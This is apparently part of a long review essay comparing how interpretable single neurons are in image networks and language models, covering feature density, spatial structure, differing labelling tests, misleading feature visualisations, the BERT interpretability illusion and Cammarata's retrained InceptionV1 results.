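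MLP neurons in language models can be active far less often. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), Li, You and colleagues trained T5-Base, a Google model, to fill in missing stretches of web text, and found that only 3.0% of its MLP neurons were active on an average token. The gap between 3% and a third is weaker support for the density argument than it looks, because the networks differ in almost every other respect too, and an active neuron isn't the same as a present feature. The best-studied curve detector, for instance, is active in 11% of cases, but mostly weakly.

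Li and colleagues also made a much closer comparison, between T5 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that reads an image as a sequence of patches. They trained ViT-B/16 to sort images into 21,000 classes and swapped its usual activation function for ReLU, which T5 also used. Both models have 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. On average, about 194 of these neurons (6.3%) were active on an image patch in ViT-B/16, compared with about 92 on a token of text in T5. This fits the density argument, but the difference is only about a factor of two.

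Even this factor may not come from the features in the data. About half of the neurons are active when training begins, and the share falls during training. To test whether the structure of natural images caused this, Li and colleagues replaced every training image with random pixels, which contain no curves or dogs. In each layer of the resulting network, fewer than 10% of neurons were active. The same was true when they kept the real images but assigned the labels at random. They suspect that most of the sparsity comes from how training adjusts the weights, and they show that, under simplified assumptions, the first steps of training reduce positive activations whatever the data. Larger models also had a smaller share of active neurons. These results suggest that the activation rate is a poor measure of how often features occur.

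Sparse autoencoders are meant to count features instead of neurons, but their counts for images and text are hard to compare. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports 300 to 700 active features per image patch in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, compared with 20 to 50 per token in GPT-2. But a patch in this version of CLIP is 32 pixels on each side, so it covers a forty-ninth of the picture and can contain much more than a token. *Prisma* (2025), which presents a toolkit for studying vision models, reports over 500 active features per patch, or 25 after adjusting for patch size, which is well within its range of 12 to 74 per token for GPT-2 Small. It also warns that the training methods for these autoencoders come from work on language, which may keep the counts for images higher than they need to be.

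The average density of features is the number of active features divided by the size of the dictionary. One of the autoencoders for CLIP has 64 features for each of the model's 768 dimensions, or 49,152 in total. With 300 to 700 of them active, the average feature is present on about 0.6 to 1.4% of patches, far below the density at which sharing stops helping in any of the toy models.

There seems to be no published like-for-like comparison of how often features occur per position in images and in text. The closest evidence is the twofold difference between ViT-B/16 and T5-Base, but the experiment with random pixels makes it hard to attribute that difference to the data.

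### Edges turn and words don't

The spatial argument is that visual features are related geometrically, regardless of how often they occur. Rotating a curve by a few degrees gives another curve, so a single description in which only the angle varies covers all ten curve detectors. Visual features also combine by position. InceptionV1's car detector, for example, responds to windows above wheels. Word meanings have no comparable spatial structure. "Law" and "medicine" aren't related by a rotation, and what a word contributes to a sentence depends on grammar and on other words that may be far away.

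(Recurring at every place isn't special to images, since a word can also appear anywhere in a passage. The difference is in angle, size and arrangement.)

This structure might lead to interpretable neurons even in a layer that is short of room. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on six features that came in three pairs, where the two members of a pair were always present together. When the features were rare, the network kept all six, with the members of each pair side by side. As they became more common, each pair gradually collapsed into one direction, which represents the combination

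$$\frac{a + b}{\sqrt 2}$$

and loses the difference between $a$ and $b$. Suppose that something similar happens to visual features that tend to excite the same filter, such as arcs at 30 and 40 degrees. The merged feature would be a slightly less precise curve detector, and anyone looking at it would still see a neuron for curves. Two rare phrases that end up on the same neuron in a language model usually have no such common description. A shortage of neurons could thus make image neurons broader and language neurons polysemantic.

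That is an extrapolation from a network with six features, though. Elhage and colleagues only say that features that occur in different rotations would be interesting to think about in this context. Some of what language models represent also varies smoothly, which makes the contrast with language less sharp. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some quantities in trained language models lie along curved surfaces, and that some concepts take up several dimensions.

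A smooth family also doesn't have to produce neurons that each stand for one member. A network could store an angle exactly as two numbers, its cosine and sine, using a few very broadly tuned neurons. InceptionV1 instead has ten fairly narrow ones. Smoothness makes such a family easy to describe once it exists, but doesn't by itself explain why training produced it.

### Locality in six vision transformers

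If spatial structure helps people understand what a network has learned, features confined to a small part of an image should be easier to interpret than features spread across it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in six vision transformers: ViT-S and ViT-B, trained on labelled images; DINOv2 and DINOv3, trained on images without labels; and CLIP and SigLIP, trained on images paired with text.

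Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the final layer of each model and tested its features, not the neurons. For each of 559 images from different ImageNet categories, they chose the three features that mattered most to a classifier built on the model. This gave 500 to 1,300 different features per model. Participants saw an artificial image made to excite a feature, nine photographs that excited it strongly, and heatmaps of where in those photographs it was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, and others described the feature in their own words. After excluding people who failed practice or attention checks, the researchers had about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

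A click scores 50 if it lands on a spot with average activation and 100 if it lands on the strongest spot. For descriptions, one score measures how well the words match the parts of the photographs where the feature is most active, with 0.19 expected by chance. Another measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

| Model | Learned from | Clicks | Match with images | Agreement between people |
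|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

To measure locality, Colin and colleagues applied a formula known as the Hoyer metric to the heatmaps. For a heatmap $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ pixels,

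$$H(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|\mathbf{x}\|_1 / \|\mathbf{x}\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $\|\mathbf{x}\|_1$ is the sum of the values and $\|\mathbf{x}\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, the heatmap (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores about 0.59, and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. They averaged this over the nine photographs for each feature and then over the features of each model. Models with more local features scored higher on all three measures, with rank correlations of 0.91 for clicks, 0.99 for the match with images and 0.82 for agreement.

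These correlations are very high, but each is based on six averages, one per model, so they don't show that the more local features within a model are the easier ones. Colin and colleagues also tested other properties, including accuracy at classifying images and several kinds of similarity to human perception, and with only six models some property might correlate by luck. Interpretability also correlated with one other property, how closely a model matched people's judgements of which objects are broadly alike, with correlations of about 0.85 on one dataset. The result for clicks has a further weakness because the same kind of heatmap was used both to measure locality and to determine the right answers, although a different way of making the heatmaps left the broad order of the models unchanged. Agreement between people is the most independent test because it compares only their words,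 and it has the weakest of the three correlations.

The setup of the autoencoders happens to separate locality from density. Each one represented every patch with 38 active features, and five of the six had dictionaries of 7,680 features. The average feature in those five models was therefore active on 38 out of 7,680 patches, or about 0.5%, yet the models' scores for clicks ranged from 71 to 86. With 196 patches per image, a feature can reach 0.5% locally, by being active on one patch in every image, or less locally, by being active on half of the patches in one image out of a hundred. This isn't a clean experiment, because the features that people saw weren't average ones and the study left out any that were active on more than 10% of patches. Still, it shows that large differences in interpretability can appear between models whose features are, on average, equally dense.

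All six models have nearly the same design, so their differences probably come from training. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored well above DINOv2. But vision transformers trained on photographs can evidently end up with diffuse features, so the spatial structure of images doesn't guarantee local ones. The study includes no language model, so it also can't show that a lack of spatial structure makes language neurons hard to interpret.

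### Early and late layers

The density argument implies that layers detecting rarer features should have more polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues report that a larger share of InceptionV1's neurons are polysemantic in later layers, and suggest that this is because later layers detect rarer things. A floppy ear is less common than an edge, so letting it share a neuron does less harm. In transformer language models, they found that neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic, which they also explain by density. If that layer has to separate different readings of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German, each reading is very rare, and the toy model predicts a lot of sharing.

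The spatial argument also predicts clean early layers in image networks, where small windows suit edges and curves, but it does not explain why the first MLP layer of a language model should be especially polysemantic. The opposite trends in the two kinds of network are probably the best evidence for density, because feature frequency could explain both without relying on the difference in design.

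These trends are not well established. Elhage and colleagues base them on their experience with the networks and don't give counts. The human ratings of AlexNet and the explanation scores for GPT-2 XL both changed with depth in the direction opposite to these trends, though neither directly measures how polysemantic a neuron is.

Activation rates are also ambiguous here. In the convolutional networks that Parashar and colleagues measured, activations were typically denser in early layers, as expected if later features are rarer. *A Low-Power Accelerator for Deep Neural Networks with Enlarged Near-Zero Sparsity* (2017) reports a similar decline with depth in AlexNet and a smaller network, but attributes it mainly to the ReLU, because zeros in one layer tend to produce more zeros in the next. Transformers don't follow this pattern. In both the image and the text models of Li and colleagues,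 the first few and last few layers were more active than the middle ones.

Later layers in InceptionV1 might also be messier because of how the network was trained. Shi and colleagues review work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features, where each feature could have its own neuron. Even in these networks, random starting weights can put several features on the same neuron, and an activity penalty or noise during training can keep them there. If a neuron became polysemantic in this way, we couldn't use its polysemanticity to infer how rare its features are.

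## The explanation from measurement: different labelling methods and images that are easier to read

Design and data can explain the gap in interpretability only if the gap is real, and the figures behind it come from two very different tests. Network Dissection counted an image unit as a detector if the regions where it responded most strongly overlapped a labelled concept with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.04. In the GPT-2 XL survey, GPT-4 predicted a neuron's activations from a one-sentence description of the neuron. A neuron counted as well explained if the predicted and real activations had a correlation of at least about 0.7, and 1.7% of neurons met that threshold. This is a much stricter test, so a neuron that easily passed the first could still fall far short on the second.

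### Overlap and correlation on one scale

Suppose a set of images has a million pixels. A concept covers 1% of them, or 10,000, and a unit fires strongly on 0.5%, or 5,000. If $n$ pixels belong to both, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{n}{10{,}000 + 5{,}000 - n}$$

An IoU of 0.04 requires $n \approx 577$. The unit therefore passes when only about 12% of its strong firing lies on the concept, and it can miss 94% of the concept's area. To compare this with an explanation score, we can treat the concept and the firing as two yes-or-no maps and correlate them. If the maps cover shares $c$ and $u$ of the pixels and share $o$ lies in both, the correlation is

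$$r = \frac{o - cu}{\sqrt{c(1-c)\,u(1-u)}}$$

With $c = 0.01$, $u = 0.005$ and $o = 0.000577$, it comes to about 0.08. Higher overlaps give the following values:

| IoU | Share of strong firing that lies on the concept | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 12% | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 27% | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | 69% | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.71 |

In this example, a unit reaches 0.7 only if nearly all of its strong activation falls on the concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best example units in the Network Dissection paper have an IoU of at most 30%. An IoU of 30% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.49 here, well below what a GPT-2 XL neuron needed to count as well explained.

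Still, 0.04 is far above chance. Two unrelated maps of these sizes would share about 50 pixels, not 577. Network Dissection picks the best match from over a thousand concepts, which makes a chance match more likely. But Bau and colleagues tested rotated units against the same concepts, and those units matched far fewer of them. That wouldn't happen if almost any unit could pass.

The example also treats firing as all or nothing, whereas an explanation score depends on how strongly a neuron fires at each token. The result also depends on the size of the concept. If the concept covered 10% of the pixels, an IoU of 0.04 would require about 81% of the firing to lie on it, and if it covered more than 12.5%, no unit that fires on 0.5% of pixels could reach 0.04. In practice, the unit may fire on more or less than 0.5% of the pixels counted, because the IoU counts only images with labels of the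 right type. A sensible label can still have a low IoU, because a unit that responds to the heads of dogs overlaps little with whole dogs, and enlarging a coarse map blurs its edges. On the language side, half of the excerpts in the usual GPT-2 XL test were chosen because they excite the neuron, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than it would be on ordinary text. The contrast between 0.08 and 0.7 is therefore only a rough guide to how much stricter the language test was.

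We can also convert in the other direction. In the audit of 300 high-scoring GPT-2 XL neurons by *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted its description, and 50% of the phrases that made it fire fitted the description. If these shares held for all relevant text, the overlap between the two sets of phrases would be

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{0.64} + \frac{1}{0.50} - 1} \approx 0.39$$

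This is nearly ten times the threshold for an image detector, yet the researchers considered the descriptions unreliable. The overlap wasn't an artefact of how they chose the phrases, because neurons paired with random descriptions had an F1 of zero. But these neurons came from the best-explained 0.6% of GPT-2 XL, so the figure shows how differently the two fields judged success but can't be used to compare their typical neurons.

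### Prediction scores for image neurons

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, applied the language test to image networks. In place of GPT-4 they used a version of SigLIP to predict activations. It estimates the probability $P(c \mid x)$ that a concept $c$ is present in an image $x$. If a description consists of concepts $c_i$ with weights $w_i$, the predicted activation is

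$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

An ordinary label is a single concept with a weight of 1. Oikarinen and Weng averaged each channel's real activations over all positions and correlated these averages with the predictions. For networks trained on ImageNet, they did this on 10,000 images they had held out when finding the descriptions.

They compared several ways of labelling neurons. MILAN uses a network that learned to describe the images that excite a neuron most. CLIP-Dissect finds a label for the most exciting images with the help of CLIP, so nobody has to mark concepts in the images by hand. Their own method, linear explanations, fits a weighted sum of a few concepts to the neuron's whole range of activation. One such description begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The average correlations for neurons near the end of each network were:

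| Network and training images | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, scenes | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | – | – | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | – | – | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | – | – | 0.05 | 0.22 |

(The dashes mark layers that have one activation per image, with no map for Network Dissection or MILAN to use.)

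For comparison, *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) puts the average explanation score in GPT-2 XL at 0.15. Network Dissection's labels thus predicted ResNet-50's neurons slightly less well than GPT-4's descriptions predicted GPT-2 XL's, and ResNet-18's slightly better. The labels that gave image networks their reputation for readable neurons therefore do about as badly as GPT-4's descriptions on the test that made GPT-2 XL's neurons look unreadable. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of test produced much of the apparent gap.

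The match is only approximate, however. Oikarinen and Weng tested on randomly drawn images, which they compare to the harder of the two GPT-2 XL tests. The average of 0.15 probably comes from the easier one. But their predictions only had to be right about an image as a whole, whereas GPT-4 had to predict which token would make the neuron fire. A Network Dissection label is also a single entry from a fixed list, while GPT-4 could write a sentence.

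The linear explanations score much higher than 0.15, but they had advantages over GPT-4's descriptions. Those for ResNet-50 combine 4.7 concepts on average, and a program fitted their weights to the neuron's activations on about 35,000 images, while GPT-4 wrote its sentence after seeing a few excerpts. The score also depends on which model makes the predictions. Oikarinen and Weng used one SigLIP model for the concepts and another for the predictions, and when they switched to a CLIP model for the predictions, the score for ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30. The neurons were the same in each case, so the threefold difference between 0.12 and 0.38 is due to how they were described.

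Descriptions of image neurons also scored poorly when Oikarinen and Weng put the predicted activations back into the network, as in the more demanding test from the GPT-2 XL survey. Network Dissection's labels for ResNet-50 scored 0.017 out of 1, and the linear explanations scored 0.073. Oikarinen and Weng note that most GPT-2 XL descriptions also scored close to zero on random text. They say low scores could come from the neurons, the descriptions or the predictor, and they suspect that many of the neurons have no simple explanation.

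This test underestimates how interpretable the best-understood image neurons are. In the first of ResNet-50's four main stages, Network Dissection's labels scored 0.03 and the linear explanations 0.23. Early neurons respond to small patterns at particular places, but the predictor only estimates whether a concept appears somewhere in the picture. Even an accurate description of a curve detector could score badly, because almost every photograph contains arcs at many angles. The shared test is therefore much more reliable for comparing late layers than for comparing early layers.

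The two vision transformers in the table have lower averages than the convolutional networks, although ViT-B/16 comes close to ResNet-50. Some of their MLP neurons had correlations above 0.9, which Oikarinen and Weng didn't see in any convolutional network, but about 5 to 7% never became active, which lowered the average. A model with a low average can therefore still have a group of neurons with very high scores. GPT-2 XL, for example, averages 0.15, but over a thousand of its neurons score above 0.8.

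### The weaker activations

Network Dissection explains only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, and many other methods explain even less. This would matter little if the strongest activations did most of a neuron's work. To find out, Oikarinen and Weng switched off each neuron of ResNet-50 in turn and recorded its impact $I_k(x)$ on every test image, an average of the changes in accuracy and in loss. They then calculated how much of the total came from the share $\beta$ of images that excite the neuron most:

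$$\mathrm{TI}_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } \beta} |I_k(x)|}{\sum_{x} |I_k(x)|}$$

The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 1.5% of its impact, the top 2% for about 10%, and the top 10% for 31%. The top 10% accounted for 39% in late layers but only 12% in the first layer, barely more than the 10% an even spread would give. The measure may overstate the importance of weak activations because it adds up the size of every change in loss, so thousands of tiny shifts count even if their directions are random. But a label that covers only the strongest activations still leaves out much of a neuron's impact.

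Methods that label a neuron using only the images that activate it most can miss a second meaning. Neuron 136 in ResNet-50's last stage fires most strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dogs and similar animals. These methods label it as a snow neuron and miss the dogs. Anyone using them to count interpretable neurons would count this one as having a single meaning, and some of the evidence for interpretable neurons in image networks may rest on neurons like it.

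### How selective the "object detectors" were

For this reason, the usual tests for object detectors can make a unit look far more selective than it is. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures on the same units of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. One common measure takes the 60 images that excite a unit most and calculates the share that show the same thing. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if that share was more than 75%.

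One unit in a fully connected layer passed with a score of 98%, because 59 of its 60 top images showed monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch pictures the network had classified correctly, and the unit didn't respond at all to 72 of the others. Lowering the threshold to best separate monarchs from everything else caught far more of them, but over 99% of the images above it showed something else.

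That last figure sounds worse than it is, because only about one in 580 of the images showed a monarch. Even a unit that responded wrongly to 10% of the other images would have nearly sixty false alarms for every monarch. Subtracting the share of other images above the threshold from the hit rate gives a measure that isn't affected by rarity. This unit scored 0.82 on it, where perfect separation would score 1. The unit carries a lot of information about monarchs, though we couldn't rely on it to detect them.

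The three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus", in two versions of GoogLeNet and one of VGG-16, did no better. None met the 75% standard, and at least one had no buses among its 60 top images. However, Gale and colleagues used the labels of whole photographs. A street scene with another label may well contain a bus, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct.

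Their results are similar in kind to those of the GPT-2 XL audit. In both cases, researchers took neurons that had done best in the original test, checked for misses and false alarms, and found many of each. A stricter test lowers the measured interpretability of image neurons as well as language neurons.

For each unit, Gale and colleagues also showed volunteers a panel of 100 images generated to excite it, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Only 4.3% of the units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet got a "yes" from at least 80% of the viewers. In the rating study of an AlexNet trained on scenes, 59% of the units in that layer had an accepted description as an object, part or scene. Training on scenes produces more object detectors, which would account for part of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from the change of method, since people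 in the rating study saw highlighted pieces of photographs and Gale's volunteers saw artificial images.

### Why pictures may be easier to label

Even with the same scoring rule, people might find it easier to describe an image neuron well than a language model neuron. They can see at a glance that fifteen photographs all show wheels, but they have to read text passages one at a time and remember them while looking for a pattern. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* says GPT-4 received five excerpts of 64 tokens for each neuron, which already add up to 320 tokens.

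A heat map helps as well, because it marks where in a photograph the unit fired. In the early and middle layers of a convolutional network, the cause must lie in a limited area around that spot. Researchers can similarly highlight the tokens where an MLP neuron fired, but the cause may be a much earlier word whose information attention passed to those tokens, so the reader has to search for it.

Feature visualisation is a third advantage for image networks. It depends on changing pixels by tiny amounts, but tokens are discrete, so a program has to swap whole tokens instead. This makes it harder to produce the kind of clear picture of a language model's neuron that made the curve detectors so persuasive.

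These differences concern how easily people can find a description of a neuron, which is separate from how simple the neuron is. To measure the effect, researchers would have to take image and text neurons known to be equally simple and check how often people described each kind correctly. Without such a test, it is hard to know how much of the gap in interpretability this effect explains. It probably affected the human ratings most, since GPT-4 wrote the descriptions in the GPT-2 XL survey and can easily process 320 tokens.

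### When optimised pictures mislead

Optimised pictures can also misrepresent what a neuron responds to. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a circuit of six units to InceptionV1. One of the six had learned to tell photographs from the artificial images that arise during optimisation. The circuit passed on the response of a feather unit when the input was a photograph, and the response of a different unit when it was an artificial image. The tampered unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but its optimised picture showed something unrelated. Geirhos and colleagues could also make the pictures show the *Mona Lisa*. Tampering with the whole last layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they gave 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical pictures without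 changing its accuracy.

Nobody tampered with the networks in which researchers found curve detectors, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested the normal InceptionV1. They used its last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. If the optimised picture for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same earlier neurons as photographs of cats. They compared the patterns of activation in each layer and put the similarity on a scale:

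$$\frac{S_{\text{picture, same class}} - S_{\text{different classes}}}{S_{\text{same class}} - S_{\text{different classes}}}$$

The second and third kinds of $S$ compare photographs only. The scale is 1 if the optimised picture resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. The result was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The optimised picture activates the final unit, but most of the network processes it differently from a photograph.

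Geirhos and colleagues also proved that an optimised picture can't guarantee much about a neuron's other responses. It shows an input where the activation $f$ is at its maximum, and at best a second picture shows the minimum. From the two extremes alone, one can always guess the value halfway between them, which is never wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

They showed that no way of using the pictures guarantees a smaller error, even if we know that the neuron is piecewise linear, as neurons in a ReLU network are. For example, two neurons could have identical optimised pictures because both respond most to the same arc, even though one of them responds almost as strongly to cat faces. This result covers the worst case and doesn't show how often real neurons behave like this.

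The evidence for curve detectors holds up fairly well against these objections. The comparison with photographs covered only units in the last layer, which are many steps from the pixels. Cammarata and colleagues also checked photographs across the range of activation, drew their own curves and examined the weights, rather than relying on optimised pictures alone. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using optimised pictures to explore and other methods to confirm. The objections are more serious for neurons that researchers labelled after looking for a few minutes at an optimised picture and some of the images that activated the neuron most.

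### One neuron, three meanings in BERT

Looking only at the strongest activations can mislead in language models too. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated unit 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they were about people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who saw only one of these sets would have found a convincing label for the unit.

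To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for single units, 82% of those for random directions, and only 14% of the sets of random sentences. The patterns in the top examples were therefore real, but each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text.

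Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest along almost any direction tend to be alike. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ between collections. Neither effect requires the direction to represent a single concept, though the researchers did find some directions that were associated with the same words across collections.

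The units in this study were coordinates of the vector that BERT produces for a marker at the start of each sentence, not MLP neurons. These coordinates are closer to those of a residual stream, and there is little reason to expect them to be special, so it isn't surprising that random directions did as well as single units. The result doesn't show that MLP neurons are equally arbitrary, but the illusion could affect any unit that researchers label from the top examples in one collection.

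It also works against the idea that measurement always makes image networks look more interpretable. Top examples made these text units look more interpretable than they were, just as they made random directions look meaningful in the image networks of Szegedy and colleagues. If researchers had judged language neurons by top examples alone, as they often did with image neurons, they would have counted many more as interpretable. In the study by Geva and colleagues, for instance, graduate students found at least one pattern for every neuron they examined.

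### Newer labels and untrained networks

Newer methods use models that connect images and text, so they depend less than Network Dissection on a fixed list of labelled concepts. CLIP-Dissect can choose from the 20,000 most common English words, and Describe-and-Dissect generates a description from the images that activate a neuron most. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to improve a label over several rounds, and compares its labels with those of both earlier methods using Oikarinen and Weng's correlation score. Researchers are thus increasingly testing labels for image neurons with the same kind of test they use for language neurons.

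Atkinson and Feucht describe another system, MAIA, that runs experiments. A version of GPT-4 that can read images proposes what a unit might detect, generates or edits pictures to test the idea, and revises it based on the unit's response. In a test on artificial neurons whose meaning was known in advance, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people. Checking a label on new pictures avoids some of the problems of relying on top images.

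A model that reads both images and text allows a fairer comparison, because one scoring rule can cover both kinds of neuron. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) takes this approach, using the correlation score from the GPT-2 XL survey. It scores image-only neurons on image tokens and text-only neurons on text tokens. For neurons that respond to both, it scores each token type separately and averages the two results. It separates the tokens because an image-only neuron does not activate on text, so a correlation there would be meaningless.

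A shared score helps only if it measures something the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested this by training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The features had automated interpretability scores surprisingly close to those from fully trained models. One possible reason is that a random network still passes on information about which word is in the input, so a feature could fire on a single word and be easy to describe accurately even though the network has learned nothing. The result concerns autoencoder features in language models, and single neurons might behave differently. But in either kind of network, a high score should be compared with the score from an untrained copy before it counts as evidence of learned structure.

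### Differences that remain when the test stays the same

Measurement can't explain why counts change when researchers apply the same test to different networks. The activation function that Elhage and colleagues tried in language models raised the share of neurons that raters judged interpretable, with the same instructions and the same kind of text. Rotating a layer of AlexNet lowered the count of interpretable units, although the images, the concepts and the threshold stayed the same. Poor descriptions by GPT-4 also can't explain the low scores of neurons in the small language model of Bricken and colleagues, because a person rated those neurons.

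For some image neurons, there is also evidence of interpretability that doesn't depend on any label or threshold. Cammarata and colleagues understood the weights of the curve detectors well enough to write a working version by hand, which can't be a product of a lenient overlap test.

Even here, image networks are somewhat easier for people to inspect, because the weights between two channels form a small grid that can be viewed as a picture, whereas the direct connection between two MLP neurons is a single number. This may partly explain why Elhage and colleagues, several of whom had worked on InceptionV1, made so little progress with the first MLP layer of ordinary transformers. But the test of the handwritten curve neurons doesn't depend on how easy the weights are to view, because a computer can compare their responses to drawn curves with those of the original neurons.

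## The view that the gap belonged to particular models and tools

Nick Cammarata helped study InceptionV1's curve detectors and started the OpenAI project that surveyed GPT-2 XL, so he worked on both sets of findings that make up the apparent gap. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as an informal essay and a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence. He thinks that ordinary design faults made InceptionV1's late layers messy and that weak tools made them look worse. With better tools, he finds readable neurons in modern language models too. If he is right, the difference to explain is mostly between early and later networks, not between images and text.

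### Retraining InceptionV1

InceptionV1's reputation for readable neurons comes from its early layers. Early researchers found almost no easily interpreted neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a network of the same size on the same images, with later design changes meant to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the new network's last layer are easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, identifies the newer design as ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt is still a convolutional network, but each block adds its output to a running sum, as in a transformer.

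Both networks were trained on the same photographs, so dogs, wheels and floppy ears were equally common for both. Feature density therefore can't be the whole reason InceptionV1's late layers were hard to interpret, although Elhage and colleagues suggested that late neurons are polysemantic because they detect rarer things. Some of these things are rare, since ImageNet has a thousand classes and a feature specific to one class is present in roughly one image in a thousand. According to the toy models behind the density argument, a network that was short of neurons should share them freely among features this rare, yet the newer network has almost no neurons that look like mixtures.

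ConvNeXt may not have been short of neurons, though. Cammarata kept model size fixed, but two designs with the same number of weights can have different numbers of neurons in a layer. InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 channels, while every ConvNeXt block contains a layer with four times as many units as the running sum has channels. If the newer network had more neurons for the same features, superposition would also predict less sharing.

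Cammarata's work on smaller networks partly answers this objection. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for specific cars. He didn't find neurons that combined unrelated things.

The result also bears on the suggestion that a transformer's design makes its neurons harder to read because they all write to a shared running sum. ConvNeXt, which has such a sum, has cleaner late neurons than InceptionV1, which doesn't. Design evidently matters a great deal within image networks, but here a feature shared with transformers went along with more readable neurons.

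Some of the improvement came from the tools. The Chinese technology site Leiphone, in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, reports that even InceptionV1 looked much more readable under the new methods. However, when Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy, so better tools can't account for all of the improvement. "Easy to interpret" is also a looser standard than a correlation between predicted and real activations. The 99% figure is more comparable to the human ratings of AlexNet, where people accepted a description for 76% of the units in the last convolutional layer, than to the 1.7% for GPT-2 XL.

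### Ten neurons in place of 480

Leiphone also describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata cut mixed3b, the layer with the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no running sum that could carry information around the layer, so it all had to pass through those ten neurons. One came to respond to curves and closed loops, replacing ten detectors for separate angles. Two others responded to round shapes.

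The experiment's result would surprise anyone who expected a shortage of neurons to produce mixtures of unrelated features. But in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, unrelated features shared space mainly when they were rare. Edges and curves are among the most common features in photographs, so the experiment is weak evidence about the many rare names and phrases that a language model has to represent.

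It is better evidence for the spatial argument, which predicts that a shortage of neurons would merge neighbouring arcs into a broader curve detector. Previously, only a toy network had supported that prediction. Cammarata's ten neurons behaved much as the argument would predict.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The neuron in mixed4e that responds to cat faces and car fronts is the most famous polysemantic neuron in the field. Cammarata now thinks it detects a shape, a sharp V that opens outwards. DeepTech深科技 reports that the faces of foxes and some rising flames and jets of water also excite it, while soft, rounded shapes usually suppress it. The wheels of a car, for instance, count against the neuron firing, even though the front of a car makes it fire. (Because of the ReLU, later layers receive only the V-shaped half of this signal.)

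The earlier interpretation was based partly on optimised pictures, which had shown eyes, whiskers and fur. According to Leiphone, the optimisation picked up traces of the many cats and dogs in ImageNet while maximising the activation. Cammarata's newer method keeps the picture closer to the activations that real photographs produce. This fits the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues found between optimised pictures and photographs in the same network.

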